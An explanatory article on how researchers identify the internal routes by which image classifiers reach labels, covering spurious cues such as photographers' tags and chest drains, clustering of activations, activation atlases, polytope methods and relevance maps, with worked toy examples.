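# Finding the internal mechanisms behind an image classifier's predictions

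## What it means for a classifier to reach one label by several routes

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "garden spider". Almost all classifiers in use today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled pictures. Such a network can give two pictures the same label through different internal computations, and each of these computations is a route to the label. It may label one photograph "horse" because one part of the network detects the animal's outline, and another because a different part detects a photographer's tag in the corner, if that tag appeared on many horse pictures during training. Finding these routes is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that explains a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts.

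### From pixels to class scores

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. The network transforms these numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture. The last layer computes one such sum per class but keeps negative values, and these sums are the class scores, or logits. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest score. The layers between the pixels and the scores are the hidden layers.

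Hidden units learn what to detect during training, without anyone choosing it. The training procedure repeatedly runs the network on labelled pictures, measures the error and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The network can therefore learn any property of the pictures that helps to lower the error. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network will exploit a predictive cue whether or not it has anything to do with the intended task. Researchers call a property that the network represents a feature, and they call a cue spurious when it goes with a class in the training data without being part of the object, as the photographer's tag does.

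One of the two network designs that recur in this research is the convolutional network. Each unit's weights form a small grid that slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This produces a map of where one pattern occurs, called a channel, and researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit. Channels in early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers to more complex ones such as a wheel or a dog's snout. Many of these networks average each channel over the whole picture just before the last layer, so the class scores depend on how much of each pattern is present, not on where it appears.

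The other design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the picture into square patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version, ViT-Base) and adds one more list that belongs to no patch, the class token. Twelve blocks then update all these lists. Each block has an attention part, split into twelve attention heads, and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron"), a small network with two layers. The attention heads move information between patches (Karayalçin et al., 2026, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*), while the MLP works on each patch separately. The network then computes the class scores from the class token alone.

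Attention heads and MLPs do not overwrite the lists of numbers. They add to them. The running total is the residual stream, and Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write its update as

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + \sum_m m^{(\ell)}$$

where $r^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a_h^{(\ell)}$ is what attention head $h$ adds there, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is what an MLP block adds. Since the total is a plain sum, a researcher can swap one term for another and leave the rest of the sum as it was. This makes the vision transformer convenient for tracing which part feeds which.

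### A horse classifier with three hidden units

A toy network is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose its last hidden layer has three units. One has activation 1 when the picture contains a horse's shape and 0 otherwise; another does the same for the photographer's tag, and another for bright grass. The score for "horse" is

$$\text{score} = 2 \cdot \text{shape} + 2 \cdot \text{tag} + 0 \cdot \text{grass} - 1$$

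and the network outputs "horse" when the score is above zero.

| Picture | Shape | Tag | Grass | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, no tag | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | horse |
| Horse on bright grass, no tag | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | horse |
| Tag, no visible horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | horse |
| Horse and tag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | horse |
| Bright grass only | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | not horse |

The picture with only a horse's shape and the picture with only a tag both score exactly 1, so no one can tell them apart from the output alone. Their hidden activations differ, with (1, 0, 0) for one picture and (0, 1, 0) for the other.

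Real networks pose the same problem. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a picture labelled "garden spider" that also contains a web. A classifier may give high probabilities to both "garden spider" and "spider web", but those probabilities don't show whether the spider, its surroundings or some mixture of the two produced them. In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026), a network assigned gene labels to specimens pooled from several studies. For 130 of 132 test specimens, it predicted a label from the specimen's own study. This pattern would appear if the network had learned to recognise studies, but also if it identified the mutant skull shapes accurately, since each study had contributed its own mutants.

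Cropping the tag out of the picture and checking whether the score falls can show that the classifier relies on the tag, without examining the network's internals. But this test depends on someone already suspecting the tag, and some cues are hard to suspect. Stojnić and colleagues studied traces of the camera model and of JPEG compression, which people looking at the pictures would mostly miss.

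### Three findings that go by the name of "mechanism"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, counted four current uses of the word "mechanistic". The broad technical use covers any study of a network's internals, while the narrow one covers only work that identifies causes. Some researchers want to reserve the word for a complete causal path from input to output. Papers on image classifiers accordingly use "mechanism" for at least three different findings: a group of pictures that the network processes alike, a set of units that the output depends on, and a causal chain of connections from the pixels to the score.

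Groups of pictures are the easiest to get, but two groups can share one route. To find groups, a researcher records the hidden activations for every picture with a given label and uses a clustering algorithm to group the pictures by similarity. For example, a hundred pictures from the toy network's horse class might all have a horse's shape and no tag, with half of them on bright grass. Their activations are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the algorithm splits them into two groups. But the grass unit has weight 0, so all hundred pictures reach the label by the same route, through the shape unit.

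Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the general form of this mistake, which is to confuse information that a network merely represents with information that later layers use. The usual way to find represented information is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the hidden activations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A probe for grass would work perfectly in the toy network. Stojnić and colleagues handle this well by measuring representation and use separately. They test whether a probe can recover the compression setting from the network's features. They also compare the accuracy of the labels when pictures of the same class share a compression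 setting with the accuracy when pictures of other classes share it instead.

The activations of one hidden layer cannot show by themselves which routes a network takes to a label, because the routes also depend on what later layers do with those activations. If the grass weight in the toy network changes from 0 to 2, every hidden activation stays the same, and so does every grouping based on them, but a horse on grass now scores 3 and an empty lawn scores 1 and becomes a "horse". *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) works this out mathematically for networks whose layers only multiply and add. In these networks, changes to the later layers can entirely change the network's function while the hidden representation stays the same. The hidden representation can also change without affecting the function, when a change in one layer cancels a change in another.

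To show that the output depends on a unit, a researcher has to change the unit's activation, for instance by setting it to zero or replacing it with a value from another picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) makes the same distinction between observing activations, which yields hypotheses, and intervening, which tests them. In the toy network, setting the shape unit to zero changes the output for an untagged horse from 1 to −1, while setting the grass unit to zero has no effect.

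Knowing that the score depends on a unit does not show what causes the unit to activate. The label "shape" is a researcher's guess from the pictures that activate the unit. Its input may come from earlier units that detect legs and manes, or from units that detect saddles and bridles. If nearly every horse in the collection wears a saddle, both versions of the network give the same activations in the last hidden layer and react identically when someone zeroes the unit. Their activations would differ on a wild horse, which wears no saddle. Some units in real networks are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Even if the score depends on such a unit, that does not show which of those features mattered for a particular picture.

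Hu and colleagues illustrate what is missing with an experiment on mice. Neurons in both halves of a motor area become active before a planned movement. This activity fits several arrangements. For example, each half could sustain the plan by itself, or each could need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. They had to compare the two interventions to learn that either half can sustain the plan and restore the other. Żukowska and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work on vision networks, which had mostly identified important units without showing how information flows between them.

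*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a six-level scale for how much evidence each claim needs. At the lowest level, a feature is statistically present in the activations, and even a tidy cluster of pictures ranks near this level. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed. The sixth requires an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

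### When the cue disappears

The route matters because pictures change. Remove the tag from every picture in the toy example. An untagged horse keeps its score of 1, and a horse with a tag drops from 3 to 1 and keeps its label. The picture that relied on the tag alone falls from 1 to −1. If most tagged pictures in the test collection also show a clear horse, accuracy there will look excellent and give no hint of this. (The toy has a real model: researchers did find a classifier that used a tag in this way on horse pictures.)

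In medicine the same fault can hurt people. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on the X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain but 0.77 for cases without, so it was worst at finding the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. The overall AUC was 0.87, which mostly reflected patients already being treated, because 80% of the positive test cases had drains.

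This gap does not by itself prove that the classifier reaches the label through the drain, because collapsed lungs that doctors have chosen to drain may simply be easier to see. Later work makes the drain a more likely explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference in performance between men and women on this task, which was no longer significant once the data contained drains in balanced proportions. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer medical model and got 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap could be small even if the model relied heavily on drains, because the study also divided the healthy patients by drain, and a drain detector can't help pick out the sick among people who all have drains. The drain labels for healthy patients were also unreliable.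 Of the five such images inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

Training data can make the two routes impossible to separate. In an experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the training set held 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 with neither. A classifier that detects only the drain makes no errors on these X-rays, so detecting the lung as well would not improve its training accuracy. The two routes give different predictions only on test X-rays with just a collapsed lung or just a drain.

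Stojnić and colleagues controlled the strength of such a link. They assigned each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 JPEG compression settings, and varied how often a training picture got its class's setting. When the link was weak, the network's learned features worked about as well for recognising ordinary test pictures as with no link. When it was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary pictures but rose on test pictures that carried the same link. The network that did worst on ordinary pictures would therefore have scored best on a test set with the same cue as the training set.

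### Why researchers take one class at a time

Most studies of routes fix a label, say "horse", and look only at pictures to which it applies, partly because each class has its own output weights. The grass unit adds nothing to the horse score but might add a lot to the "golf course" score, so whether grass matters depends on the class. Fixing the label also removes the differences between classes, such as horses and spiders. These account for most of the variation in activations across a whole dataset, and would hide the subtler difference between a horse recognized by its shape and one recognized by its tag. A single class is also small enough for a person to look through the pictures, which is how the radiologist found the drains.

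Even a single class can be too coarse to analyse as a whole. If half the pictures in a horse class have only the shape and half have only the tag, the average activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0). These give a score of 1, which is exactly right for every picture, but no picture in the class produces those activations. There is a related weakness in work on circuits, the subsets of units or connections that researchers propose as the part of a network that carries out a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit can match the network well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs. Żukowska and colleagues define a circuit for a class by whether it preserves the network's performance over a set of correctly classified pictures. In the horse example, a circuit that passes this test has to contain both the shape unit and the tag unit, but researchers would still have to divide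 the pictures within the class to learn which ones depend on which unit.

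## Grouping the images of one class by their activations in one layer

The usual way to divide the images of a class is to cluster their activations in one hidden layer. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) did this in *No Subclass Left Behind* to find unlabelled subgroups on which a classifier performs badly. In one of their networks, which classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, the activations for benign images with a brightly coloured patch lay apart from those for other benign images, although the labels did not mention patches. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) recount in *Probing clustering in neural network representations* that clustering the activations of an X-ray network revealed a large group of collapsed-lung cases with chest drains. Researchers also use clustering to look for backdoors, which are triggers that someone has planted through the training data.

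### From a folder of images to a set of groups

The researcher first chooses a layer, which limits the kinds of difference that the groups can reflect. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) found that lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, tended to group images by spatial properties such as shape, and higher layers by details specific to a class. The last hidden layer is closest to the class score, but it isn't always the best place to look for subgroups. *Intraclass clustering* (Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2021) measured how much activations vary within a class compared with the whole dataset. This ratio tended to grow with depth and then fell sharply in the last hidden layer, perhaps because training packs each class tightly just before the final classification. The best layer also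 depends on the network. Nguyen and Kornblith got the best groups at the very end of ResNet-50 but a little before the end of VGG-16, both convolutional networks. Some methods avoid the choice by linking clusters across layers.

The next step is to run the network on every image of the class and store the activations. The images can be those that truly belong to the class or those that the network assigns to it. The choice matters because, in the toy horse classifier, selecting images by their true labels would leave out the picture with a tag and no visible horse, which is the clearest example of the tag route.

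Each unit in a convolutional layer has one activation per position, for example 49 on a 7 by 7 grid, and the researcher has to pool these into one number. Suppose a tag in one corner gives a unit an activation of 9.8 at one position and 0 elsewhere. The maximum is 9.8, but the average is only 0.2, the same as for a unit with an activation of 0.2 everywhere. Averaging can therefore make a small, distinct cue look like a faint background. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer took the maximum, which preserves the cue but loses how much of the image it covers. However, if the network itself averages over positions before its last layer, that layer receives exactly these averages.

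Each image is now represented by a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most researchers shorten these lists before clustering. *Class Introspection* (2021), which grouped explanations of individual predictions instead of activations, gives the usual reason, which is that in a space with many dimensions even the nearest point can be extremely far away. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Sohoni and colleagues used UMAP, which maps images into a few dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours close.

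UMAP can make groups look much more separate than they are. A striking example comes from a study of Inka khipus, records made of knotted cords. It measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares an image's (or here a khipu's) average distance $a$ to the others in its group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An average score near 1 means compact groups that lie far apart, and an average near 0 means overlapping groups. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) reports a score of 0.817 on a two-dimensional UMAP map of the khipus, but 0.062 for the same groups in the original 27 dimensions. The researchers then shuffled each measurement independently across khipus, which destroys any real relationships between the measurements. Clustering the shuffled data produced groups with a higher average score, 0.259, in the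 original dimensions. Anyone who clusters activations can run the same check, and should probably distrust a cluster plot that comes without it.

The choice of clustering algorithm also matters. The k-means algorithm divides the images among a fixed number of centres, assigning each image to the nearest. Agglomerative clustering starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, using a chosen rule for closeness. HDBSCAN groups images in dense regions and can leave scattered images ungrouped. Nguyen and Kornblith compared several of these algorithms on classes that each contained four hidden subclasses. They measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their group. With four equally large subclasses, purity can't fall below 0.25. On one dataset, k-means and Ward's merging rule, which keeps groups compact, both reached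 0.368, while merging the groups with the closest pair of images reached only 0.268. Even the best algorithms were far from recovering the subclasses.

The number of groups is usually unknown. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard methods often missed small groups even when these were well separated, which is a serious fault when the rare cases are the ones the network gets wrong. Asking for many groups finds more of the small ones but also produces spurious ones, so they used the silhouette score to choose a number, split the groups further to look for small ones, and filtered out splits that seemed spurious. The silhouette score is not very sensitive, though: in simulations with two subgroups, *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) found that only large differences spread over many measurements passed the usual threshold of 0.5. Two routes that differ in only a few units could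 easily fail this test.

Finally, a person looks at images from each group and guesses what they have in common. It helps to pick these images at random, because the ones nearest the centre of a group will look more alike than the group as a whole.

### Activation atlases and the baseball in the whale picture

An activation atlas is a map of what a layer responds to, made of synthetic images instead of groups of photographs. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, and recorded the activations of all channels in a layer at one random position per photograph. They used UMAP to arrange the million lists of activations on a flat map. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and adjusted an artificial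 image until it produced roughly that average. In the resulting grid of small images, animal heads gradually give way to fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water.

To make an atlas of a single class, Carter and colleagues estimated how much each activation contributed to that class's score, kept only those that contributed strongly, and arranged them in a new layout with t-SNE, another map-making algorithm. An atlas for "red fox" in a blog post by Carter (2019) shows pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds.

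These regions may be parts of one route rather than separate routes. The atlas samples one random position from each photograph, so it can't show which parts occur together in the same photograph. If every fox photograph showed an ear, a snout and some snow, the atlas would still have a separate region for each of the three. In a middle layer, the activations that support "fireboat" fall into areas for windows, cranes and water, which Carter and colleagues interpret as components that later layers combine. If that is right, the three areas belong to one route.

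In the atlas's best-known result, Carter and colleagues compared the activations that favour "great white shark" with those that favour "grey whale". The shark side included the expected water and fins, but also an image that looked like a baseball. In the last layer before the class scores, the same kind of activation supported various ball classes, most strongly "baseball". They attributed this to one detector responding to both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark.

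They tested this by pasting a picture of a baseball into a photograph that the network labelled "grey whale". A small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". In a larger test, they pasted each of ten patches, including some for other pairs of classes, into 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The label changed to the intended one about two times in five, or about half the time when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also pasted in patches of random noise for comparison, because any patch might change the label by covering part of the whale.

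It's impressive that a map led people to a mistake they would hardly have guessed. The test shows that something in a baseball picture can raise the shark score, which the map alone could not establish. But it doesn't show that InceptionV1 relies on baseballs to recognize great white sharks in ordinary photographs, which rarely contain them. On those photographs the detector may well be responding to the mouth, as it should. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* contrasts such a reused detector with a cue that is associated with a class. The network had learned to associate noodles with woks, and pasting noodles into pictures of frying pans caused a misclassification 45% of the time. Noodles are thus a better candidate for a second route to "wok", even though some patches that exploited reused detectors worked up to 93% of the time.

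The atlas has limits as a way of finding groups. Carter and colleagues tested their patches on only one network and didn't find a working patch for every pair of classes. The map also changes with the settings of the algorithm that makes it, and a badly chosen grid can average away an important feature. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and other clustering algorithms too, but judged the resulting images worse and harder to interpret. Readability is a reasonable basis for choosing a visualization, but a more readable map isn't necessarily more faithful. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) later confirmed that pasted objects are a common weakness. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, they automated the search, reproduced the earlier ImageNet cases and found hundreds more.

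### Whether networks really separate subgroups

Training gives a network no direct reason to tell apart two images with the same label, so clusters within a class might be an accident of the algorithm. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer looked for evidence in more than 500 networks. Some of these had learned the 20 broad classes of CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures in which each broad class contains five narrower ones. For each narrow class $C$, they measured how well a unit $n$ separates it from the rest of its broad class, $R$:

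$$\frac{\mu_{n,C}-\mu_{n,R}}{\sigma_{n,C}+\sigma_{n,R}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's values before it replaces negative sums with zero. Another measure was the silhouette score of the narrow classes in a layer. The remaining two measures used only the amount of variation within a class, so they needed no narrow labels.

Networks that scored higher on these measures also tended to do better on new pictures. For the networks trained on broad classes, the rank correlation with test performance was between 0.70 and 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The best rival measure, based on how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights, reached 0.47. In one network, a single unit gradually came to separate rockets from the other pictures in their broad class, as if it had been trained to detect them. Few narrow classes had a unit this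 selective.

This is good evidence that networks learn distinctions finer than their labels. It is weaker evidence for clusters, because activations that spread out evenly within a class would also raise the two measures of variation. The correlation also does not show whether the rocket unit contributes to the broad label.

To test the clusters, Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on broad classes such as "bird" or "garment", each made up of four ordinary ImageNet classes, and then clustered the activations within each broad class. The clusters matched the hidden subclasses only weakly. When they shuffled the subclasses so that each broad class combined unrelated things, the match improved greatly. They suggest that a network can recognize related subclasses by their shared features, but may have to learn separate features for unrelated ones. If that is right, clustering works best for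 classes that the network recognizes by several separate sets of features. But most classes in real datasets are more like the unshuffled ones.

In the same study, clusters from vision transformers matched the subclasses less well than clusters from convolutional networks did. The transformer was also less accurate, getting 81.3% of the unshuffled broad labels right against 92.2% for ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

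Its most troubling result is that several networks with the same design and data grouped the images differently when trained from different random starting weights. Their groupings matched the true subclasses about equally well, but the adjusted Rand index between them, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was low in most layers.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a class contains four ponies (P1 to P4) and four carthorses (C1 to C4):

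| Training run | One group | Other group | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P1, P2, P3, C1 | P4, C2, C3, C4 | 0.75 |
| B | P2, P3, P4, C2 | P1, C1, C3, C4 | 0.75 |

Each run puts six of the eight pictures in a group where their own kind is the majority. But each group from run A splits evenly between the two groups of run B, so knowing a picture's group in one run doesn't help predict its group in the other.

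The clustering algorithm in the study was deterministic, so its own randomness can't explain the disagreement. Each network may have learned different distinctions. Or the activations may have spread out without clear gaps, so that small differences determined where the algorithm divided them. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different consequences for anyone looking for routes. The groups were much more consistent in the last layers of networks trained on shuffled classes, where they also matched the true subclasses well.

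Imperfect clusters can still be useful for finding subgroups that a network handles badly. Sohoni and colleagues used the accuracy on the worst cluster to estimate the accuracy on the worst true subclass in four image classification tasks. The average error of this estimate was less than half the gap between the overall accuracy and the worst subclass accuracy. When they retrained the networks to do well on every cluster, the error rate on the worst subclass fell by 22% on average.

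### Grouping images by which units are on

Another way to compare images is to ignore how strong the activations are and record only which units are on. Most units in these networks are either off, with an activation of zero, or pass their sum along unchanged. Once the pattern of on and off is fixed, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. For all activations $h$ that produce the same pattern $c$ in the later layers, the class scores are

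$$F(h) = W_c h + b_c$$

with the same weights $W_c$ and constants $b_c$. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proved that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using these regions to explain networks. The pattern can cover several layers, so it also describes which units an image's activations pass through on the way to the score. That makes it closer to a route than a list of activations from one layer is. There are far too many polytopes to study one by one, but neighbouring polytopes differ in a single unit and usually apply similar weights. The paper therefore proposed grouping nearby polytopes, measuring the distance between two polytopes by the number of units that differ between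 their patterns (the Hamming distance).

In one experiment, they applied HDBSCAN to activations from layer 4c of InceptionV1, taken at one position per image. Most of the clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as a particular kind of animal. This supports the proposal less than it seems to, because the algorithm grouped ordinary activations and did not use the on and off patterns. Almost any theory of these networks would predict that similar images have similar activations.

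A more specific prediction was that, for a given distance, images of different classes should have more polytope boundaries between them than images of the same class. Black and colleagues found this in a trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was statistically clear but small, and it grew in layers nearer the output. Another prediction was that the network's label should change where boundaries are dense. This held only partly, because when they scaled activations up, the label often changed where boundaries were sparse.

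Chang and colleagues developed a practical method, Relaxed Decision Regions, based on which units are on or off. It starts from one image and finds its nearest neighbours by Hamming distance, usually five to ten images including the original. Among the units that are in the same state for all of these images, it selects about nine to fifteen whose state is most unusual in the rest of the data. Every image with the same states in those units belongs to the group. Using fewer units gives a broader group. Unlike k-means, the method doesn't divide up a whole class, and a group can include images from several classes.

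They tested the grouping on networks trained only to tell cats from dogs, and checked whether the groups recovered the breeds. Between 35% and 41% of the images in a group were of the same breed as the starting image, depending on the network, compared with 24% to 30% when straight-line distance replaced Hamming distance. A comparison based on the angle between lists of activations did nearly as well as Hamming distance on one network and worse on the other two. So the patterns carry useful information, but even in the best case most of the images in a group were of other breeds, and telling cats from dogs may not require distinguishing breeds.

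Images with the same pattern of active units don't necessarily get their scores in the same way, either. In the toy horse classifier, two pictures might have activations (1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 1, 0) for shape, tag and grass. Both have the shape and tag units on and the grass unit off, and both score 1.2. The first gets nearly all of its score from the horse's shape, and the second from the tag.

### A clean split by grass

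Besides splitting one route into two groups, an irrelevant unit can hide the difference between routes, which is the main weakness of clustering activations from one layer. The toy classifier's score is still 2 · shape + 2 · tag + 0 · grass − 1, but suppose now that the grass unit's activation can be as high as 5. Take 100 pictures labelled "horse", 25 of each kind:

| Picture | Shape | Tag | Grass | Score |
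|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape and grass | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tag only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tag and grass | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Two shape pictures, one with grass and one without, lie 5 apart. A shape-only picture and a tag-only picture lie $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or about 1.4, apart. With two groups, k-means searches for the split with the smallest sum of squared distances to the group centres. That sum is 50 for a split by grass and 625 for a split by route, so k-means splits by grass, and each group contains equal numbers of shape and tag pictures.

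The usual checks make the grass split look better than the split by route. The silhouette score is 0.86 for the grass split and 0.23 for the split by route. PCA down to one dimension would keep the grass direction, which accounts for 93% of the variation, and discard the difference between shape and tag entirely. Inspecting the pictures wouldn't help much, since one group plainly shows horses and tags on grass and the other doesn't. With four groups, k-means can find all four kinds of picture, but there are only two routes, and the activations don't show which divisions matter.

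Rescaling the units so that they all vary equally solves this case, because the distance due to grass becomes 2 and the distance between routes becomes about 2.8. Recording only which units are on also works, because grass changes one unit and the route changes two. Both remedies fail if three units respond to grass in the same way, for example to its colour, texture and brightness. Grass then produces a rescaled distance of about 3.5 and a Hamming distance of 3, compared with about 2.8 and 2 for the route. Real networks have many units that matter little to any given class because they are used for other classes.

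Sohoni and colleagues show that if a network makes more mistakes on one subgroup than on another, the two must be separable to some degree in its activations, and more so the larger the gap. But separable subgroups don't always have different error rates. The grass groups are perfectly separable, and the network gives every picture in both of them a score of exactly 1. Collecting more pictures of the same kinds wouldn't change the split, because the clustering never uses the output weights.

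## Weighting activations by their effect on the class score

In the toy horse classifier, the grass unit split the pictures because its activation varied so much, even though its weight in the horse score was 0. Multiplying every activation by its weight before clustering fixes this. The product is the unit's contribution to the score, and for grass it is zero however green the picture is:

| Picture | Activations (shape, tag, grass) | Contributions to "horse" |
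|---|---|---|
| Shape only | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Shape and grass | (1, 0, 5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Tag only | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Tag and grass | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 2, 0) |

The 100 pictures now fall on two points, one for each route, about 2.8 apart. K-means with two groups separates the pictures by route without error, and the silhouette score of the split by route rises from 0.23 to 1.

Contributions also don't depend on the scale of a unit's activations. If someone doubles every activation of the tag unit and halves its weight, the classifier behaves as before. This changes the distances between the pictures' activations but not the distances between their contributions.

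### Why this is exact only in the last hidden layer

With $h_j$ for the activations in the last hidden layer, the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k = \sum_j w_{kj} h_j + b_k$$

The contributions $w_{kj} h_j$ and the constant therefore add up exactly to the score. But the label depends on which class has the highest score. If the toy example had a second class, "cow", and the grass unit had weight 2 for both classes, bright grass would add 10 to both scores and never change which is higher. It would still be the largest contribution to "horse", so clustering would again split the pictures by grass. Using the difference between the two classes' weights removes the grass contribution, but requires choosing a class to compare with. A classifier that decides on each label separately doesn't have this problem, but ImageNet classifiers choose one label out of a thousand.

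Units in earlier layers have no single weight in the score, because their effect passes through other units that may be on or off. The usual substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one activation changes slightly:

$$c_j = h_j \, \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_j}$$

As long as no later unit switches on or off, these contributions plus a constant still sum to the score. They can be badly misleading all the same. Suppose that the shape unit gets its activation from two earlier units, one for a horse's head and one for its legs, and that either is enough:

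$$u = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{head} - \text{legs}), \qquad \text{shape} = \max(0,\ 1 - u)$$

If both earlier units have activation 1, then $u$ is 0 and stays at 0 when either of them changes a little. Both gradients are therefore zero, so both contributions are zero and the constant accounts for the entire score. But setting both units to zero changes the shape unit from 1 to 0, and the picture loses its label. A horse with only its head in view, where the head unit has activation 0.8, gets a contribution of 1.6 from that unit. Weighting by gradients would put these two horses far apart and show no reason for the fully visible one's label.

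### Relevance maps and the copyright tag

Layer-wise relevance propagation carries the weighting all the way back to the pixels. It starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer in proportion to what they contributed. It then divides each unit's share among that unit's own inputs, and continues until every pixel has a number, its relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

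Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer. If a unit with relevance 1 receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevance 0.75 and 0.25. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. Plotted as an image, they form a relevance map.

Researchers can measure $z_{ij}$ with several rules, and they choose one for each layer. Some rules treat positive and negative contributions separately, and the crudest divides relevance equally among all inputs. Different rules give different maps of the same classifier, so a bright region on a map is only a hint about where to look for a cue.

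*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses relevance maps to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's reactions. One classifier was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It uses a fixed procedure to describe the edges in many small regions of the image, summarises their statistics in a long list of numbers, and applies one set of learned weights to that list. The two performed almost identically on horses, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

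Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to group them. It takes the relevance maps of all test pictures of a class and shrinks each one to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. It then builds a similarity graph that links every map to its nearest neighbours. If $W$ is the table of links and $D$ is a diagonal table with each map's total number of links, the graph's structure shows up in the eigenvalues of

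$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four maps have one link between the first two and another between the last two, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link with strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only the first is now exactly zero, but the second is close to zero and a large jump follows, which still suggests two groups. SpRAy uses this jump (the eigengap) to choose the number of groups, then assigns the maps to them by applying an algorithm such as k-means to the eigenvectors.

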